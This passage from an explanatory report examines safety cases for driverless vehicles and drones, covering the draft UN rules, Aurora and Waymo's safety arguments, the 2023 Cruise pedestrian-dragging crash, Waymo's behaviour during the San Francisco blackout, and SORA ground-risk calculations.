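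The definition of a road user can change what the claim covers. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, a group that campaigns on behalf of animals, proposed counting animals as road users. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), from the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations, records that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some other experts asked whether the proposal would require cars to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question until July.

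The draft's requirements for driving are mostly qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a car brakes hard for a plastic bag and is hit from behind, an assessor would have to judge whether the ADS caused the collision. The draft also requires the ADS to give immediate feedback when a user tries to switch it on, because a user who wrongly believes it is on might let go of the wheel.

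The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible, because an error in a simulator can affect thousands of tests. For example, if the simulated tyres grip a wet road better than real ones, every simulated wet-road test will make the car look safer than it is. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

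The manufacturer is also examined, because it may change a car's software many times after the car's only assessment. It needs a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures that handle safety from development through use on the road, and regular independent audits of that system.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. That makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a known test, but two authorities could also reach different decisions on the same safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, a lenient decision in one country could allow the car to be sold in the others.

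GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an exchange between countries that drafted the rules. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. Countries that rely on a foreign approval therefore have a strong interest in how well that authority can assess a learned driving system. China's planned standard addresses this problem differently, by adding uniform test scenarios and more detailed requirements.

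### Unreasonable risk and the careful driver

"Unreasonable risk" is an old term in car engineering. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as risk that people would judge unacceptable in a given context by the moral standards of their society. This definition identifies whose judgement matters but gives engineers no target crash rate.

The UN rules also set a standard based on human drivers. Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, quotes the regulation as requiring the ADS to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the draft as requiring both this and freedom from unreasonable risk. Matching a careful driver is therefore necessary but not sufficient. For example, if a fleet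 matches careful drivers overall but has a camera that fails in low sun, leaving off a cheap lens hood that would fix it could still be an unreasonable risk.

A competent and careful driver is also better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, and impaired or distracted drivers cause 30 of them while driving 5 per cent of the miles. The other drivers cause 70 crashes in 95 per cent of the miles, and at that rate they would cause about 74 over the full distance. A driverless fleet with 90 crashes over the same distance would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one.

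Manufacturers have to construct the comparison with a competent and careful driver themselves, because no register of such drivers exists. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to the official guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they define such a driver and allow for differences between countries. They could use a model of a reference driver, a list of careful behaviours, or appropriately selected and processed crash data, and no method would be presumed better than the others.

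The choice of reference driver can decide the result. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars, 13 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, and every vehicle brakes at 7 metres per second squared:

| | Speed before the child appears | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 10 m/s | 0.7 s | Hits the child at 4 m/s |
| Driver who reacts normally | 10 m/s | 0.9 s | Hits the child at 6.6 m/s |
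| Driver who slows down beside parked cars | 8 m/s | 0.9 s | Stops after 11.8 m |

The driverless car does better than a driver who only reacts but worse than one who expected a child. A manufacturer that models only reaction times could therefore pass a comparison that a careful driver would consider lenient. A list of driving behaviours can help because it can include slowing down beside parked cars. Two British agencies have developed such a list for automated vehicles from the framework for the human driving test.

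Some people who responded to the British government thought even a careful driver was too low a standard, given what the technology can do. Companies answered that nobody had defined or measured a higher standard, and that it would conflict with the international rules. The Department for Transport sided with the companies in its draft, partly because a higher standard would delay any safety benefits. British law also requires the principles to aim for roads that are safer with authorised driverless vehicles than without them.

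### Monitoring and what should reopen the claim

An authority approves a vehicle before anyone knows how a large fleet will behave. The UN rules therefore require the manufacturer to monitor its vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the results to update its list of hazards. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft guidance covers safety after deployment. The guidance explains existing duties without creating new ones.

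Each vehicle must also record safety-related data. Sidley says the draft requires the data to be in a standard format, protected against tampering, and retrievable by investigators through an electronic connection. The manufacturer must also supply the information others need to interpret the data.

A May 2026 proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have required camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The working party adopted a later revision. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 105 metres in 7 seconds, so the images from before a crash would usually be enough to show whether a pedestrian was visible. The manufacturer would need other logs to show why the car had turned into a closed road two minutes earlier.

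Recording events is useful only if someone has decided beforehand which ones count against the claim. A single event can be enough if, according to the safety case, it shouldn't happen. For example, if a car drives into a flood without detecting it, the claim that the car stays within its operating domain is in doubt, even if nobody is hurt. The manufacturer should then restrict the cars in heavy rain while it finds out why the car didn't detect the flood.

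Other events matter only when they become frequent. Suppose a safety case assumes one emergency stop for a pedestrian per 10,000 miles, so a fleet that drives 50,000 miles a week should average five stops a week. If the assumed rate is correct and the events are independent, nine or more stops would occur in about one week in 15, and twelve or more in about one week in 180. A manufacturer could investigate at nine stops and reopen the claim at twelve. It shouldn't wait for an injury, because an emergency stop shows that a person and a car came too close.

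A safety case can also go out of date without any change to the cars. If a city allows a new kind of fast electric scooter, the safety case's list of road users is incomplete from the first day. In Britain the government must check each year how well the driverless fleet has performed against its safety principles. A fleet could drive among the new scooters for months before that review, so the manufacturer is better placed to notice them.

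Some subjects may get fuller rules later. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an NHTSA document for the drafting group's October 2026 meeting, with possible chapters on subjects including remote assistance, emergency responders, maintenance and behaviour after a crash. Remote assistance matters for the authority structure because a claim about a driverless car may depend on a person who can advise it remotely.

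### Aurora's claim, from public roads to one route

Aurora published its *Safety Case Framework* in 2021, four years before it ran trucks commercially without drivers. Its top-level claim is that "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five branches support it:

| Branch | Subclaim in plain words |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation. |
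| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when parts of it fail. |
| Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and corrects the unreasonable risks that it finds. |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust. |

Two of the five branches are about the company, as is the UN requirement for a safety management system. Separating the first two branches is also useful, because a truck's record of driving well for a million miles would not show whether it could respond safely to a blown tyre.

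However, the top-level claim is too broad to support a decision to deploy. It doesn't name a truck, a software version or a road, and "public roads" includes icy mountain passes. Aurora narrowed the claim before the commercial launch it announced on 1 May 2025. It completed the safety case for driverless Peterbilt trucks running its driving system between Dallas and Houston.

With the fields from Yang and colleagues filled in, an illustrative claim for that launch might begin, "This Peterbilt model, with this hardware and this software release, is acceptably safe to haul freight without a driver between these terminals in Dallas and Houston, in the conditions listed." Narrowing the claim this way saves a lot of work, because the engineers can list the junctions, ramps and roadworks on one route and test the truck at each of them, without needing evidence about snow in Colorado.

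A developer also has to extend the narrow claim one condition at a time, with new evidence for each, even though the truck is the same. Aurora added night driving in the summer of 2025 and a second Texas route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, later that year. Darkness changes what the sensors can detect, and a new route brings new roads and longer distances between places to stop.

Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, Peterbilt's parent company, because the truck had some prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the truck could drive safely without one. Aurora's system remained responsible for all the driving, including pulling over if something went wrong.

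This disagreement concerns the limits of Aurora's evidence. Aurora can test its own software, but the software relies on brakes, steering and wiring from another company. If the truck maker isn't ready to vouch for those parts in driverless use, Aurora's safety case has a subclaim that depends on the truck maker's confidence. The request shows that a truck maker can have a say in the authority structure even when another company makes the claim, though it doesn't show that the parts were dangerous.

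An observer also affects the value of the miles that follow as evidence. The truck has done all the driving if the observer never touches the controls, but if that person would have braked in an emergency, people on the road had protection that an empty cab would not provide. The claim should therefore specify whether someone is in the seat and what that person may do, and Aurora should record any intervention.

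Aurora planned to introduce a truck from another maker, International, in 2026 and run it without an observer. That would remove PACCAR's objection but also change the embodiment. Suppose a loaded truck is travelling at 29 metres per second and its brakes act after 0.3 seconds. If it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in about 93 metres. If the replacement decelerates at only 4, it needs about 114 metres. Software that keeps a safe distance in one truck could follow too closely in the other, so Aurora can't simply reuse the first truck's braking evidence for the second.

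### Waymo's criteria for a software release

Waymo releases new software more often than Aurora changes trucks, and it has to renew its claim each time because the new release may drive differently. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, gives guidelines for deciding whether a release is ready. This involves assessing the residual risk and judging the release against several criteria together.

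The criteria cover different ways a release could be unsafe. Some address engineering hazards, cybersecurity and performance in collision-avoidance tests. Others address predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that get stuck and block the road. The company also assesses how it manages known risks and responds to problems in the field.

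A single crash rate would take too long to establish, although it would be simpler. If careful human drivers have one serious crash every 4 million miles, and a release drives 12 million miles before it is replaced, those drivers would average three serious crashes over the same distance. A release that was no safer would still have about a 5 per cent chance of having none. The company would therefore need a release to have no serious crashes just to show that it was probably safer than those drivers, and by then the company would already be retiring the software.

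A car can also achieve a good crash rate by driving badly. A car that brakes hard at every shadow may rarely hit anything in front of it, but other cars will hit it from behind. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may have few crashes and still block an ambulance. If separate criteria cover these behaviors, a reviewer can reject the release for either one without waiting for the crash rate to rise.

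Applying these criteria still requires judgement. If a release lowers predicted collision risk by 10 per cent but breaks traffic rules slightly more often, the reviewers have no formula for deciding whether to accept it. Averaging the scores would let the gain offset the loss, which Yang and colleagues avoid with their weakest-dimension rule.

The paper describes approval as internal company governance, in which staff review the evidence and senior people take responsibility for the decision. It also lists limitations for other firms that want to copy the process, since the criteria depend on a working safety organisation. An obvious weakness is that the company that approves the release also profits from it. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an outside authority would have to examine the safety case before approving the vehicle, although the manufacturer would still produce most of the evidence.

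### What the crash figures show

Once the cars have driven far enough, Waymo can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by the company covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The reductions against human drivers were:

| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury | 85% |
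| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 92% |
| Crashes that injured a cyclist | 82% |
| Crashes that injured a motorcyclist | 82% |

The government's document gives these figures without confidence intervals, which matter most for serious-injury crashes because there are so few of them. As an invented example, suppose the cars had 2 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13, a reduction of 85 per cent. Observing 2 crashes is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true average anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the reduction could be as low as 44 per cent or as high as 98 per cent. Even an interval that wide would clearly favour the cars.

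The comparison is weaker for deaths. The United States has somewhat more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance might be much safer than human drivers or no safer at all.

A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for the driving population as a whole. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on the same crash reports, but Waymo supplied the data for its cars in this study too. The department notes that the findings apply to one operator and may not hold for others or for British roads.

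The results are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. They don't show that the latest release is as safe as the earlier ones that drove most of the miles. They also compare the cars with actual drivers, including drunk ones, while the comparison in the UN rules is with a careful driver. Waymo has addressed this by comparing its software in simulation with a model driver who is never distracted or impaired. The department says such a driver may, under some definitions, resemble a careful and competent one.

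### Koopman's objection to a good average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks "absence of unreasonable risk" is too weak a test for driverless cars. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen argue that a vehicle without a human driver also has to respect legal and ethical constraints, and that low overall risk doesn't make up for breaking them.

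One of his concerns is that a lower injury total can hide a shift of harm from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 90 people in cars and 10 pedestrians each year. If driverless cars replaced them and injured 40 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, total injuries would fall from 100 to 60, but injuries to pedestrians, who didn't choose to ride in the cars, would double. The same could happen in a warehouse if a robot cart made the work safer for forklift drivers but more dangerous for night-shift cleaners.

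The other concern is negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't use twenty years of safe driving as a defense. Koopman and Widen want the same duty of care to apply when a computer drives. On this view, a car that runs a red light has failed in that duty, however many lives the fleet saves elsewhere.

Waymo's cars have already had this kind of failure despite a good crash record. In late 2025 the company recalled its software after cars in Austin illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo reported no injuries, so the incidents would not have changed its injury rate, even though the law on school buses exists to prevent this behaviour.

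The developers reasonably reply that a risk can be unreasonable even when the average is good. Waymo's release criteria include traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and its crash figures show large reductions for both groups. Those figures are strong evidence against a transfer of harm from car occupants to pedestrians. Companies also told the British government that a standard higher than that of a careful driver would be neither realistic nor measurable, and several respondents warned that it could delay the benefits of driverless vehicles.

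The reply works only if the developer applies the separate criteria, and outsiders need to be able to check that it does. "Pedestrians" is a broad group. The total for all pedestrians could improve while the risk rose for wheelchair users or for children near school buses, and a fleet might drive for years before it had enough crashes to show this. When the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart considered safety standards for driverless vehicles, they discussed the fair distribution of risk separately from how high the overall standard should be.

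The law can also require more than a low crash rate. Under British law, a driverless vehicle must be able to travel both "safely and legally", so a manufacturer can't offset illegal driving with a good safety record. The best way to address Koopman's concerns in a deployment claim is to write them into the acceptable-risk criterion. The criterion would set limits on total harm and on harm to each group that bears the risk, and would list acts, such as passing a stopped school bus, that reopen the claim even if nobody is hurt.

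## The 2023 Cruise crash: what a claim about recovery must cover

A deployment claim also has to cover what a vehicle does after something goes wrong. The vehicle should then reach a minimum-risk condition, the engineering term for the safest state available to a robot that can't continue its task. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with nobody on board dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco road while trying to reach that state. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

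The fullest technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) contains a redacted version of Exponent's report, along with the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on what Cruise told the authorities. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines of the two reports and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light. His figures come from those reports, so his paper isn't an independent check on the speeds and distances.

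### Twelve seconds at Market Street

At about 9:29 in the evening, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

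| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking. | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan. | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight swerve to the right. | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and 0.23 seconds later the left front wheel runs over her. | 18.6 mph |
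| 1.78 | The car stops. | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath. | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the movement and traction control cuts in. | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations makes the car begin a final stop. | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, 20 feet (6 metres) beyond its first stop. | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her only by starting to brake at −0.78 seconds, the moment she landed. A human driver who took 1.1 seconds to react would have covered about 30 feet before braking, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

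That comparison is fair only if the driver had no earlier reason to slow down. At −4.8 seconds, the Cruise car's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between the two. But the planning software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent also says that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because the Nissan hit the pedestrian more than two seconds before the last moment to brake.

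### A planned response to the wrong collision

The second movement was a planned safety manoeuvre. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the software chose whether to pull over or stay put after a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

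To locate the impact, the software used the position where its sensors had last tracked the object. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors used for this tracking. Only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which the planned response was to stop in the outermost lane. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

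The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was even though the software chose the wrong response. But the car's map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software tried to move the car into the lane it already occupied.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented the dragging, which happened because the software had the woman's position wrong. The software also intermittently failed to classify her as a pedestrian, but after a collision it treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible person. The car therefore moved off under rules that already allowed for having hit someone.

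The distance could have been much longer. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's cars were programmed to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet. This one stopped after 20 feet because a check for impaired driving detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. The software still had not identified a person under the car.

### The missing subclaim

Cruise's argument for pulling over needed a subclaim such as this:

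*After a collision, the vehicle does not move until it has established the position of every person it may have struck, including anyone underneath it.*

The word "established" matters because a rule that lets the car move unless it detects a person will wrongly let it move whenever its sensors are blocked, and a collision with someone on the ground is likely to block them. If the rule keeps the car still until the space is confirmed clear, a blocked sensor only causes a delay. Koopman similarly wants the position of every vulnerable person to be unambiguous before the car moves.

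The developer could support the subclaim in two ways. It could add sensors that cover the space under the car, then test them with dummies in awkward positions, including one with only a leg showing. Alternatively, it could have the car wait for a person to check. That needs less evidence about the software, but the developer must show that the person can see enough. On the night of the crash, a wide-angle camera on the left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving off.

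A car that waits can also block traffic, including emergency crews. Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for this, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have shaped the design. He still thinks a brief wait for remote help is justified. A car that stops on a railway crossing might be an exception, but the developer should document and justify each such exception in advance.

### What a recovery subclaim must state

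A recovery subclaim needs more than a precondition for moving. For a robotaxi that may have hit someone, the entries might be as follows, with invented values:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The car detects contact, or loses track of a person within 5 metres. |
| Target condition | The car stands where it stopped, with brakes held, hazard lights on and a line open to remote staff. |
| Preconditions for moving | Remote staff have located everyone whom the car may have struck, and nobody is under it or in its way. |
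| Deadline | Remote staff answer within 30 seconds. If they don't, the car stays put and alerts the emergency services. |
| Limit on attempts | The car makes one attempt to move. Any unexplained resistance ends it. |
| Restart authority | The emergency crew releases the car, and then a named member of remote staff enables it. |

The trigger for staying still must include losing track of a person, because that person may be in more danger than one the robot is still tracking. Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just hit a few feet away, and it had no rule for staying still when that happened.

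A claim about recovery must describe the condition the car is meant to reach, because "minimum-risk condition" doesn't specify one. Koopman notes that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it. Cruise's cars were designed to respond differently to different faults, from pulling over to stopping quickly in the lane. An assessor who read only that the car "achieves a minimal risk condition" couldn't tell which of these the car would do with a person underneath it.

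A deadline matters even when the car eventually stops. The Cruise car came to rest five seconds after traction control first activated. If it had been required to stop within one second of unexplained wheel slip, the dragging would have ended about four seconds earlier. Exponent describes the final stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that the documents define it as gradual, which fits the timeline better.

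The limit on attempts prevents a car from trying again just because it met resistance. If a wheel slips because someone is trapped, a second attempt with more torque will make the injury worse.

People who can see the scene should have first authority over whether the car restarts. City emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to ask Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still. The reports don't show that the crews could have prevented a restart themselves. Koopman also found no sign that Cruise had called the emergency services, although a bystander had. A restart rule works only if someone is available to apply it, though how many cars each remote operator can supervise is a separate question.

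### The recall and the restart of the fleet

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground every car until they had a fix. According to Quinn Emanuel, the chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify doing so, given the cars' overall safety record. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

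According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That would be rare for any one car, but 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. Dragging a person should therefore be one of the events that stop the whole fleet after a single occurrence, whatever the average injury rate.

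The November 2023 recall covered 950 units of the driving system and changed the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they returned to service.

Replaying the crash is necessary evidence for a restart, but it supports a claim about only that collision. The car must also stay still after a collision when the victim is a cyclist, the impact is at the rear or the map has a different error. A better response after a collision also doesn't make the collision less likely. NHTSA was separately investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians in the road. On 2 October the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing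 its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers slow down for people in crosswalks.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether other Cruise cars could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement at a meeting on 3 October.

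More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before that meeting. The company's representatives played, or tried to play, a 45-second video over a poor internet connection, but didn't mention the dragging. They focused on showing that the Nissan had struck the pedestrian first. Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators, concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. Whatever the intention, the DMV didn't have the most important fact about the crash when it was judging whether the fleet was safe.

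The DMV's conditions for reinstatement are a good outline of a restart argument. Cruise had to explain the root cause, show how it had tested its changes, assess whether the second movement posed an unreasonable risk, and explain why it hadn't shared complete data at first. These answers would have addressed both grounds for the suspension, while a software update addressed only one.

Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December 2023 it laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

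### Waymo and the power cut

Standing still can be hazardous when many cars do it at once, even though the Cruise crash suggests it is the safe choice. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless cars stopping at dark lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that the cars blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, impeded emergency vehicles.

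Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a "confirmation check" first, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo said the cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. However, AllMind's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a summary of Waymo's post, says a concentrated spike in these requests contributed to congestion.

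Requesting remote help is cautious and causes little disruption when one car does it, but staff can fall behind when many cars request it at once. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends 5. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will stand in the road for five minutes before anyone answers.

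A safety case that treats the cars' stops as independent would miss this. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to stop, much as the failure of a shared power supply could disable both of the warehouse arm's safeguards. It can also disrupt the mobile network that the cars need to request help. SiliconANGLE (2025) links the longer stops to poor connectivity.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals. That is plausible, since human drivers were stuck too, but it doesn't excuse a fallback that added stationary cars to the junctions. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in phases to avoid more congestion. Waymo also began updating the software to give the cars information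 about power cuts and make them proceed more decisively.

Waymo acknowledged that its confirmation process dated from early deployment and needed to match its current scale, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters report. The process was no longer adequate once the fleet had grown, even though the cars were not at fault. Koopman and another engineer, Missy Cummings, told Reuters that operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a more serious test.

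The claim should therefore state the fleet size and include a subclaim about simultaneous stops, such as "During a citywide loss of power or mobile service, no more than five cars wait in traffic for help, and none waits inside a junction." Testing one car at one dark traffic signal can't support this subclaim. The operator would have to simulate help requests from the whole fleet while reducing the network's capacity, and show that cars request help before they enter a junction.

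This subclaim doesn't conflict with the one missing from the Cruise case if the two have different triggers. A car should clear the junction unless it may have hit someone, in which case it should stay. Both situations may still require help from the same remote staff, so requests after a collision need to go to the front of the queue. Otherwise, a request from a car with a person underneath could wait behind 100 requests about traffic lights.

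## Drones: turning a risk target into a required failure rate

The UN rules for driverless vehicles describe acceptable risk in words, while European drone regulators set it at fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. An engineer can use that number and the place where a drone will fly to calculate how often its operator can be allowed to lose control of it. A drone that is reliable enough to fly over farmland may have a failure rate ten times higher than the limit for a town.

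The method is called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators. JARUS (2024) released version 2.5, which the EU's aviation regulator adopted in 2025.

### SORA's standing in Europe

EU law sorts drone flights into three categories. The "open" category is for low-risk flights, and the "certified" category is for the riskiest, such as those that carry passengers. SORA is for the "specific" category in between, where the operator needs an authorisation from a national authority.

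The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted SORA 2.5 on 15 September 2025 as an "acceptable means of compliance", a non-binding standard that operators can use to show that they comply with the law. The decision, *Executive Director Decision 2025/018/R*, also left the previous version, SORA 2.0, in force.

A claim that a drone "complies with SORA" needs to state which version, because the version used can vary by country and date. Norway's Civil Aviation Authority said it would accept new applications under SORA 2.0 until 31 March 2026 (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). Its authorisations last two years, so some operators could still be flying under the old version in 2028. Britain has its own version, which took effect on 23 April 2025 (sUAS News, *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM*, 2025).

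### From a flight plan to safety objectives

The European text of SORA 2.5, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), has ten steps. One of its examples is a drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second. Suppose an operator wants to use this drone to deliver parcels between villages.

The operator starts with a concept of operations, which describes the flights, the drone, the crew and the procedures. The operator marks out the space for normal flight, a margin around that space for handling problems, and a buffer on the ground where the drone should come down if the crew loses control. Under the simplest rule, the buffer is at least as wide as the maximum height of the space above it, so a 100-metre ceiling needs a buffer at least 100 metres wide.

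The operator then looks up the ground risk class. It depends on the drone's size and top speed, and on the highest population density under the flight area and buffer. This is part of EASA's table:

| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
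| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If the villages and fields have fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, the delivery drone is in class 5. The operator can lower the class with measures that protect people on the ground, and each one-class reduction corresponds to roughly a tenfold cut in risk. Fitting the drone with a parachute, supported by good enough evidence, would lower its class to 4. A flight that remains above class 7 is outside SORA's scope.

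The air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. Class a is for airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use. The operator can lower the class by restricting where and when the drone flies, then deal with the remaining risk with observers or equipment that detects other aircraft.

The two classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. With ground class 4 and air class b, the delivery drone is at SAIL III. Without the parachute, it would be at SAIL IV. In air class c, it would be at SAIL IV with or without the parachute.

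Before turning to the safety objectives, the operator must consider what happens if the drone flies away. The area to check extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the delivery drone, that distance is 5.4 kilometres. The more people in this area, the stronger the evidence must be that the drone will stay out of it.

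A 2019 accident in England shows why this step is necessary. According to the *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document* from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), a remote pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram drone during a demonstration and operated its kill switch, which had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area, but nobody was hurt.

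The SAIL also determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives. Four of them show the pattern:

| Objective | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound operating procedures | Medium | High | High | High |
| Proper maintenance | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| A design that considers system safety and reliability | Not required | Low | Medium | High |
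| Essential components built to an airworthiness standard | Not required | Not required | Medium | High |

These grades depend on how well a measure works and how sure the authority can be that it works, and the lower of the two sets the grade. An excellent parachute gets a low grade if the only evidence for its performance is the operator's word. Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole robots.

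In the last step, the operator assembles the claims, requirements and evidence into a portfolio, which EASA describes as a safety case. Up to SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's statement that the drone meets the design requirements. At SAIL IV, EASA verifies the design, and at SAIL V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, as a crewed aircraft does.

### The arithmetic of ground risk

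Behind the classes is a short calculation, which SORA's Annex F sets out. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is the rate at which the operator loses control, times the number of people per unit area, times the area that a crash affects, times the chance that a person hit is killed:

R = λ × D × A × p

Here R is expected deaths per flight hour, λ is losses of control per flight hour, D is people per square metre, A is the crash area in square metres, and p is the chance that a person who is hit dies.

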